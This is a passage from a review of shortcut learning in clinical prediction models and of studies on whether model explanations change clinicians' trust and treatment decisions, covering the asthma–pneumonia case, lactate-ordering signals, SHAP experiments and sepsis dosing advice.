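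*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) examines how accurate a model can be using records of clinicians' actions without the test results. The study used hospital charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A charge shows that a patient had a troponin test or a dose of a diuretic, but not what the test found. The data consisted of demographics, details known at admission and charges up to the end of the first calendar day, with no vital signs or laboratory results.

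The table compares the AUROC of this model with the best published results from a benchmark that used full records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

| Outcome | Charges model | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the charges model's improvement over chance was between 78% and 89% of the benchmark's. The comparison is rough because the benchmark came from different patients at two hospitals and used a full 24 hours of data. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the charges model had only half an hour of data.

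This doesn't prove that models with full records rely on clinicians' actions. When a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor orders a drug to raise it, and a model could rank patients equally well using either the pressure or the order. A charge for a ventilator is also good evidence about the patient's lungs. But a model with an AUROC of 0.89 may give doctors only information they could already infer from their own orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individuals should first outperform the charges model.

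### When the signal helps and when it fails

A hospital can reasonably use its doctors' worries to forecast how many beds it will need next week. A night-time order summarizes an examination and years of experience that the record may not otherwise contain. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest another use for a model of clinicians' actions, comparing it with a model that analyzes scans. If the doctors' orders after a lung scan imply low risk but the scan model detects a probable clot, someone should look at the scan again.

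A test order is a less helpful signal to the doctor who placed it. Suppose she suspects a heart attack and orders a troponin test, which comes back normal. She rules out the heart attack, but the order is still in the record, so the model may still show a high risk. She may then order more tests to find out why, which makes her patients' records unlike those in the training data.

If a model relies on whether doctors ordered a test, a change in ordering habits can make that signal useless. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 30% of patients, of whom 25% die, while 5% of the untested patients die. A model whose only input is "lactate measured" gives risks of 25% and 5%, and its AUROC is 0.71. Then the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, with no change in the kind of patients it admits. The model now gives every patient a risk of 25%, although only 11% die, and its AUROC falls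 to 0.5.

Moving to another hospital can have a similar effect, as Pike found when the timing features of his Boston-trained model didn't help on eICU.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical shortcut comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable rules learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

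The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The model had learned their risk with that treatment. If doctors had used its prediction to decide who could go home, these patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

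The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk if those women had received extra care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

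Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalized additive model, with added terms for some pairs of inputs, on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, and its graphs showed the asthma effect again. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

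Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know what will happen with the usual care, while a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know what would happen without that care.

Deleting the asthma input and retraining may not remove the effect, because other inputs can take it over. The pneumonia data also record wheezing, which is common in asthma. In a linear regression on these two inputs, leaving out asthma changes the weight for wheezing from b_W to

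b_W + b_A × δ,

where b_A is the weight for asthma and δ is how much more common asthma is among patients who wheeze. Suppose b_A is −0.6 and b_W is +0.2, and 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. The new weight is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, so wheezing now appears to protect patients. Logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way, and a neural network can combine many such inputs.

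In an additive model, researchers can instead set the asthma term to zero after training without changing the other terms, so wheezing keeps its weight of +0.2. But the model then predicts the same risk for a patient with asthma as for a similar patient without it, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. Experts can change the term to raise the predicted risk, but they have to choose the size of the increase themselves, since the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment.

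### Shortcuts in scans

Models also learn shortcuts from medical images. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays could also identify the hospital where an image was taken. This helped them predict pneumonia because it was much more common at some hospitals than at others. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on features such as text markers at the edge of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists further examples, including chest drains in X-rays and ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on them will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

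Networks can also infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which clinicians can't do, but they don't necessarily use race to make a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs, so diagnostic training had apparently added little, if any, encoding of race.

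### Race, insurance and missing values in records

Written records can reveal race more directly. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) ran two language models on MIMIC-III discharge summaries from patients recorded as Black or white. Each model had a feature that responded to references to African-American ethnicity. By itself, this feature identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. Deleting the race column but keeping the notes therefore does not remove race from the data.

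Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed an audit that looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It gives each attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the outcome, measured by the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Y | A) is what remains once the attribute is known. In the lactate example, knowing whether a patient had the test removes about 11% of the uncertainty about death. Detectability is how well a second model can work out the attribute from the inputs. An attribute that scores high on both could be a shortcut, even if developers never include it as an input.

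The team applied the audit to 34,386 MIMIC-III records with 40 features, using death as the outcome. Many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. The audit covered race and insurance too, but the team had to merge or drop categories with fewer than 100 patients, so it provides little information about small ethnic groups. Insurance is also hard to interpret because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so insurance type partly indicates the patient's age.

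A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. For example, patients receive drugs to raise their blood pressure because they are in shock, and shock is a good reason to predict a higher risk. Drenkow and colleagues say that someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether an attribute is a shortcut.

In another dataset, which covers stigmatizing language in notes from Johns Hopkins, clinical specialty was more informative than race or sex about two of the three kinds of language studied. But about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black and all the obstetric patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat Black or female patients differently.

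### Do explanations expose an unknown shortcut?

Developers often justify explanations as a way to find such faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. That fault is easy to recognize because everybody knows that snow isn't part of a wolf, but faults are harder to find when reviewers don't know what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created that situation deliberately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand images, they added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how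 often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They classed networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the shortcut, and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

The researchers then measured how similar the explanations were, on a scale where random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 is very similar. When the tag was in the image and the network relied on it, maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so the methods could confirm a suspicion about the tag. But maps from normal networks also resembled the ideal map, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network used it. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blur.

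A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag might see only images without it. On those images, maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, though by their own rule of thumb the first three scores indicate weak similarity, so those maps differed. That difference is of little use to a hospital, which has only one model and no normal model to compare it with.

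They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). Only some were told that the model might rely on a shortcut. SmoothGrad, one of the explanations, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Influence functions show the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

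| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV requires someone to name a concept before testing for it, so it works best for a reviewer who already suspects a problem. Without a warning, the results were slightly better than the paper's title suggests. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the normal model's, although a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

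*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective. The participants in the dog study weren't clinicians, but other researchers have since shown deliberately biased models to clinicians.

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. Explanations might work better on hospital records because the inputs have names. Ramadan and colleagues saw from the model's weights that it was using codes for cardiac arrest and palliative care, and length of stay came first in many charts in the Australian ward study. Someone who reads "length of stay" on a chart can ask why it is there, even if they hadn't suspected it.

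A shortcut in a time series may be spread over hundreds of cells, each with a tiny attribution. Shortcuts can also be hard to see in explanations of brain scans. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on datasets deliberately unbalanced by sex or race. The networks learned the shortcuts, but the attribution maps didn't show them clearly, so the researchers had to compare how the maps ranked whole brain regions. The evidence on race was weaker because the data included few Black patients.

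### Reading "lactate measured" as "lactate"

A doctor can miss a shortcut even when the explanation shows it correctly. Suppose the model from the lactate example also uses the test result. Having the test adds 1.85 to the predicted log-odds of death, and this patient's healthy result of 1.0 subtracts 0.3. A faithful chart would show a long red bar for "lactate measured" and a short blue one for "lactate value". A doctor in a hurry may notice only the red bar and the word "lactate" and conclude that the patient's circulation is failing, when the result suggests the opposite. If the chart combines the two effects, she sees a single red bar of 1.55 beside a normal result.

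Because intensive-care doctors expect to see lactate on such a chart, knowing medicine makes this shortcut harder to notice.

The pneumonia model provides a real example, because its dataset recorded blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, as 0 when nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model predicts a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors skip the test in people who look well. A chart for one of them could correctly show that urea nitrogen lowered the predicted risk, but a reader would naturally think that a test had shown healthy kidneys. The model's readable graph helped reveal the problem because it showed an impossible value of 0 for most patients. The graph for heart rate had no data between 40 and 120, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the dataset also coded rates in the normal range as 0.

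### Direct tests

Developers who suspect a shortcut can test for it without relying on an explanation. The simplest test is to remove the suspected input, retrain the model and compare the two versions on the same patients. A large fall in AUROC shows that the input added something the others couldn't replace. If the AUROC stays the same, either the input didn't matter or the remaining inputs contain the same information. For example, deleting the mask from the MIMIC-III benchmark leaves the preset values in place, so a first heart rate of exactly 86 still suggests that nobody measured it. Developers can check whether the remaining inputs contain the same information by training a second model to predict the deleted input from them.

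Developers can also train a model on the suspected inputs alone, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did with charges. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* takes a related approach. It fills in missing results for 39 laboratory measurements before making predictions, acknowledges that some information about which patients had which tests remains, and reports control analyses of how much that information contributes to the predictions.

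A tougher test uses patients in whom the pattern is reversed. Drenkow and colleagues did this with an artificial column. They made it identical to the outcome, flipped some of its values at random to weaken the link, and then trained a model with it. In one test set the column kept its link with death, and in another it was always the opposite of the outcome. By repeating this with links of different strengths, they estimated how much a real attribute of the same utility could harm the model's performance. For some MIMIC-III attributes, the AUROC could fall by as much as 0.2. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the model can detect the attribute perfectly and that the pattern reverses for every patient. No change in hospital policy is likely to cause such a complete reversal.

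Testing the model on real patients is more realistic, if the hospital can find suitable ones. For the lactate shortcut, it could look for patients whose lactate was measured only because of a standing order, and for very ill patients whose lactate was never measured. If the model overestimates risk in the first group and underestimates it in the second, it is probably relying on whether the test was ordered. For the asthma shortcut, the hospital would need pneumonia patients with asthma whom doctors treated at home. There would be few of them, and their asthma would probably be mild.

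Comparing subgroups is easier because it needs only the existing test set. Among patients who all had a lactate test, "lactate measured" has the same value, so it can't help the model rank them. If the AUROC is much lower in this group than overall, part of the model's overall score may come from the shortcut. But the AUROC could also be lower because patients whom doctors chose to test are more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

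Comparisons by race and insurance should include calibration. Suppose uninsured patients get fewer tests than equally ill patients with insurance, and the model treats a missing test as a sign of lower risk. It could rank patients well within each group and still underestimate the risk for uninsured patients. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths would reveal this, but only in a large enough group. With 200 uninsured patients and a death rate of 11%, chance alone could move the ratio by about 40% in either direction.

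## Do explanations change clinicians' trust and decisions?

Most clinicians say they want explanations, but explanations may not change their decisions. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, using interviews and surveys to learn what clinicians want and experiments to learn what they do.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and to say what they would want to know about the system.

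The clinicians mainly wanted to see which variables had triggered the alarm, so they could compare these with their own reasoning and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know how certain the model was, and would accept one that was sometimes wrong if they understood why. Seeing similar past patients appealed to them less, at least in departments where nobody has time to read old cases. They said they would keep using a tool only if it stayed accurate for their own patients, which an explanation can't show.

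Those clinicians were reacting to an imaginary system, but Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 clinicians real explanations of a model that reads MIMIC-III admission notes and predicts death in hospital. About 78% of the participants were nurses and only three were doctors. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention weights, three similar patients from the training data, and reasons written by GPT-4, a large language model.

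Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best, and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody put attention first, and 21 participants complained that its highlights, which included words such as "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. Explanations that showed similar patients ranked last for use in practice, yet more participants said their trust increased with similar patients or written reasons than with either kind of highlighting. So even in stated opinions, the explanation that people trust may not be the one they want to use.

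GPT-4 wrote its reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the model's internal calculations. The favorite explanation was therefore a plausible argument for the prediction, and the survey did not test whether it reflected how the model made that prediction. Hou and Wang made sure beforehand that none of the examples contained obvious mistakes, but a hospital system that explains thousands of predictions a day would not have that check.

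Clinicians' preferences also depend on how an explanation is displayed, even when the numbers come from the same method. In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three displays of SHAP values for a patient's risk of needing a ventilator. They preferred a heat map to a bar chart and to a force plot, which shows how inputs raise or lower the predicted risk.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, reports strong support for SHAP. One clinician liked the chart because it ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as most important, which matched the clinician's own first guess. This clinician was judging the chart's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Most participants called the display intuitive once someone had explained it.

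Explanation methods often disagree, as the tests described earlier showed. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, who did not regard such differences as a major concern, provided that the alert was accurate. The tool in the study gives up to eight hours' warning of a patient's deterioration. For one patient, the top factor from one explanation method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method did. For another, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

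That condition is hard to meet at the bedside. Rahman and colleagues showed only correct alerts, but a nurse who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether it is correct. If two charts show different reasons for an alert that may be false, the disagreement could reasonably make her more cautious, though the interviews don't show whether it would.

Trust also depends on how risky the task is. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which treatment program a patient needs. The psychologists liked explanations that resembled the questionnaire scores they already used, but they trusted the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview.

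All these studies measure clinicians' preferences, which can help a designer choose between two charts, but none compared clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation. Several are also very small. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other ways of explaining predictions of which COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed. It had ten participants, and its authors caution against generalizing from them.

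### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

The simplest measure of how much an AI's advice influences clinicians' decisions is agreement, the share of decisions that match the advice. But agreement also includes decisions that the clinician would have made anyway.

Switching avoids this problem by recording clinicians' decisions before and after they see the advice and counting how often those decisions change. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed drugs for simulated patients with sepsis and then saw what an AI system suggested. They changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. This figure doesn't show how much they changed their prescriptions, because a small adjustment counts the same as a complete change of plan.

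For doses and other quantities, weight on advice measures the size of the move:

weight on advice = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose).

Suppose a doctor plans to give fluid at 100 ml an hour and the system recommends 200. If she settles on 140, the weight is 40/100 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is unreliable when her initial plan is close to the recommendation. If she begins at 190 and ends at 170, the weight is −2, although she has changed the dose by only 20 ml an hour. If she begins at 200, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore need a rule for such cases.

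None of the three measures shows whether the advice was good. If 200 ml an hour would have overloaded the patient's heart, the doctor who moved to 140 scored higher than the one who stayed at 100 but made a worse decision.

### Why two reviews disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 experiments and observational studies in which health professionals used AI advice. Nineteen of them examined explanations. The table shows how many of these found an effect on performance (usually the share of correct decisions) or on trust and related attitudes.

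| Outcome | Studies | Rose with explanations | No difference | Fell with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and related attitudes | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The review's abstract states that explanations increased clinicians' trust, but its counts don't support so general a claim. A fall in trust can also be desirable. In some of the studies, trust fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice.

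A count like this weights small and large studies equally, and a study that found no difference may have had too few participants to detect one. The study conditions also differed from those in an intensive care unit. Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, while 26 were surveys and 17 were laboratory simulations. Most asked clinicians to make a diagnosis, and 29 used images or video. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so there is little direct evidence on how the three are related.

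A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable. It covered 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in clinicians' opinions and in objective measures. The review still calls the evidence "methodologically fragile".

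The inclusion rules could explain much of the difference. Suppose a team shows a heat map to eight radiologists, who rate its usefulness at 4 out of 5. Ud Din and colleagues would include this study but rate it at high risk of bias because it had fewer than ten clinicians. Jackson and colleagues would exclude it because they required studies to have at least 30 participants and to test the effect of some factor. At the last stage of screening, they rejected 222 articles for having too few participants and 209 for not testing a factor's effect.

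The rating of 4 out of 5 had no comparison group, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same system without a heat map. Small studies also produce more extreme results by chance, and teams are probably more likely to publish the encouraging ones. The focus on imaging seems a less likely cause, since most studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues also used images.

The two reviews reach similar conclusions about attributions such as SHAP. Ud Din and colleagues found that attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but that their effect on decisions was less clear.

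Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (August 2026) reported on an experiment in *Nature Medicine* with primary care physicians and members of the public. The experiment found that adding explanations to an AI recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations.

### Prescribing for sepsis

Two of the intensive care studies closest to this question used the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues built it from the records of 17,083 MIMIC-III patients. They used reinforcement learning, a technique for finding the series of actions with the best eventual result, in this case survival.

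For each four-hour step of a patient's stay, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements. It considers 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. For each group, it estimates how good the outcome would be after each treatment and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Past records can't confirm that the recommendation is right, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. The experiments could therefore measure how much the advice influenced clinicians, but not whether it improved their decisions.

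In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each and asked them to prescribe both drugs. (The team includes developers of the AI Clinician.) The doctors saw the patient's data either alone or with the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestions plus a simple explanation of which inputs mattered most. Every doctor worked in all four conditions, with different patients in each.

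The table shows how far the doses moved from those that doctors prescribed for the same patients without extra information.

| What the doctor saw | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestions changed prescriptions, and adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The shifts probably overstate the influence of the advice, because they count movement in either direction, so two groups of doctors who prescribed differently by chance would also show a shift. The 70 ml shift in the group that saw other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. This overstatement matters less when comparing the AI's suggestions with and without an explanation, since chance would inflate both shifts.

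Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the lack of an effect. The suggestion alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. The explanation may have been too basic, and some doctors commented that the inputs it listed made little physiological sense. The doctors may also have decided early on whether to use the explanation or ignore it. They spent little or no extra time on it, averaging 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 with the plain suggestion, a difference that was not significant.

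Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0. The ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained suggestions, so a survey about usefulness alone would have poorly indicated which doctors were following the advice.

### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, looked more closely at how clinicians handle this kind of advice. They retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from the database. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI and saw a recommendation in words for the second. The recommendation came with a SHAP chart for the third patient and with a chart of five possible treatments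 for the fourth. This second chart showed the AI's score for each treatment and how often doctors had chosen it in the past.

On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But every clinician saw the versions in the same order, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the system.

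The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor as the AI about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw, compared with 33% without a recommendation. With 24 decisions in each condition, that is a difference of about two decisions.

Even the 42% agreement rate is weak evidence that the AI influenced clinicians. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most of the senior doctors in the study chose without it. Across the 72 decisions made with AI, the clinicians departed from the senior doctors' majority choice 36 times, and only 6 of those decisions fully matched the AI's recommendation. So in about 24 of the roughly 30 decisions that agreed with the AI, the clinician also agreed with most of the senior doctors.

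The AI did have an effect, but agreement is too crude a measure to detect it. Agreement with the senior doctors' majority fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it, though this difference was not statistically significant. The recordings suggest why clinicians could move away from the usual choice without adopting the AI's. Twelve of the 24 took part of a recommendation and left the rest, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For example, one doctor accepted that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours, which an agreement score treats as a rejection.

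Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. Three either followed a recommendation completely or ignored it, depending on how unsure they were, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The negotiators rated the AI as more useful than the others did (4.6 versus 2.8), so ratings had some connection with behavior here, unlike in the study by Nagendran and colleagues.

The SHAP chart sometimes made doctors question the AI's advice. One doctor couldn't see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and decided against the recommendation. Another had expected the chart to include central venous pressure and spent effort trying to work out where the advice came from.

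The chart didn't explain the treatment, although both reactions would make sense if it had. Sivaraman and colleagues had used SHAP to show why the program put a patient into one of the 750 groups. The program chose the treatment for that group in a separate calculation, which the chart left out. The kidney test helped identify the group but may have had no direct bearing on whether fluid was better than a vasopressor, so a doctor could reject the advice by mistaking the test result for the reason behind it.

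Some objections had nothing to do with explanations. One doctor compared the third of the program's five fluid levels, 75 ml over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven of the clinicians said they would go and examine the patient, for example by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. The AI has no access to the results of such examinations, and a better chart would not provide them.

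### SHAP charts with a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians, found a larger effect on decisions. The clinicians read six written cases and saw the AI's result alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and an interpretation in clinical terms. The researchers varied the order of these conditions, so growing familiarity can't easily explain the differences.

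The table gives the average weight on advice for several groups. The rows overlap, because each clinician has both a rank and a department.

| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

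Faculty moved about a third of the way towards the advice when they saw only the result, and almost three-quarters of the way when they saw the full explanation. The clinical interpretation was always shown with the SHAP chart, so the experiment can't show whether the interpretation alone would have had as large an effect.

Surgeons' trust rose clearly with explanations, but their reliance on advice showed no clear increase. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 25.1 when they saw only the result to 30.9 with the full explanation. The weight they gave to advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). Among emergency department staff, trust rose by a similar amount, from 24.5 to 31.4, but the weight they gave to advice almost doubled. The trust scores alone would have suggested that both groups responded in the same way. However, the groups were small,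 so the study may have missed a real increase in surgeons' reliance on advice.

Across all participants, trust, satisfaction and ease of use correlated with acceptance of the advice. This seems to conflict with what Nagendran and colleagues found, that usefulness ratings did not predict behavior, but the two analyses may have measured different relationships. Trust and acceptance both tended to rise as the system displayed more information. If the correlation combines all three conditions, it could appear even if more trusting clinicians were no more likely than others to accept a given piece of advice.

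It is less clear why SHAP increased reliance in this experiment when feature importance had no effect on sepsis prescriptions. These clinicians may have found the inputs on the chart more sensible than the intensive-care doctors did.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where doctors looked while they treated six simulated patients with sepsis. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked for a prescription, and the AI's recommendations came with four types of explanation. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much attention they paid to them. This is another reason to doubt questionnaires as the only test of an explanation. Gaze is also an imperfect measure, since a doctor can take in a simple chart at a glance or stare at a confusing one.

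### Experienced and less experienced clinicians

One might expect beginners to benefit more from AI advice than specialists. A trainee who is right 65% of the time would do better by always following a system that is right 80% of the time. A specialist who is right 85% of the time would do worse that way, and benefits only if she can recognize when the system is right and she is wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether experts and non-experts respond differently to AI advice. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, the advice improved performance about equally for both groups in nine studies, more for non-experts in six and more for experts in two. Experts trusted the system less than non-experts did, or found it less helpful, in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. They followed its advice less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship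 between expertise and following the advice.

Results about explanations specifically are scarcer and inconsistent. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's recommendation was uncertain. In another, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Two of the clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought that explanations were mainly for junior staff, but in the experiment with clinical interpretations, the full explanation raised the weight on advice more among faculty (by 0.39) than among residents (by 0.22). The faculty had started lower, and both groups ended at 0.73. Some of the inconsistency may arise because studies define "expert" differently, as someone with more years in practice, a higher rank or the right specialty.

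In the prescribing experiment, doctors' years of clinical experience had essentially no correlation with how far their fluid doses were from the AI's (r = 0.001). More experienced doctors' vasopressor doses were very slightly closer to the AI's (r = −0.086, p = 0.047), but Nagendran and colleagues do not count this as significant, and it would explain less than 1% of the variation.

Experience with the particular system may matter more than experience in medicine. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations help establish trust at first but matter less as clinicians learn from use whether a tool is any good. The clinicians in Toronto had said much the same about their own patients. Neither sepsis experiment could observe this learning, because the sessions were short and participants never found out what happened to a patient after following the AI's advice. The doctors in the prescribing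 study spent about 80 seconds on each of their 16 patients, a little over 20 minutes in total, and the sessions run by Sivaraman and colleagues lasted 20 to 50 minutes.

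## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

An explanation that leads clinicians to accept more of a model's advice is only useful if the advice is usually right. Suppose that clinicians are right 60% of the time when they reject the advice and decide alone, and that explanations raise their acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80% and of wrong advice from 40% to 60%.

If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, clinicians without explanations accept its advice in 56 of those 80. They decide the other 24 alone and get 14.4 right. In the 20 cases where the model is wrong, they reject its advice 12 times and get 7.2 of those right. In total, they make 77.6 correct decisions. The table gives the totals for this model and for one that is right half the time.

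| Correct decisions per 100 cases | Model right in 80 | Model right in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 77.6 | 62 |
| With explanations | 78.4 | 58 |

For each case where the advice is right, the explanation adds 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 correct decisions. For each case where the advice is wrong, it removes 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12. The explanation therefore helps only if the model is right more than three times as often as it is wrong, meaning its accuracy is above 75%. For specialists who are right 80% of the time on their own, the model's accuracy would have to be above about 89%.

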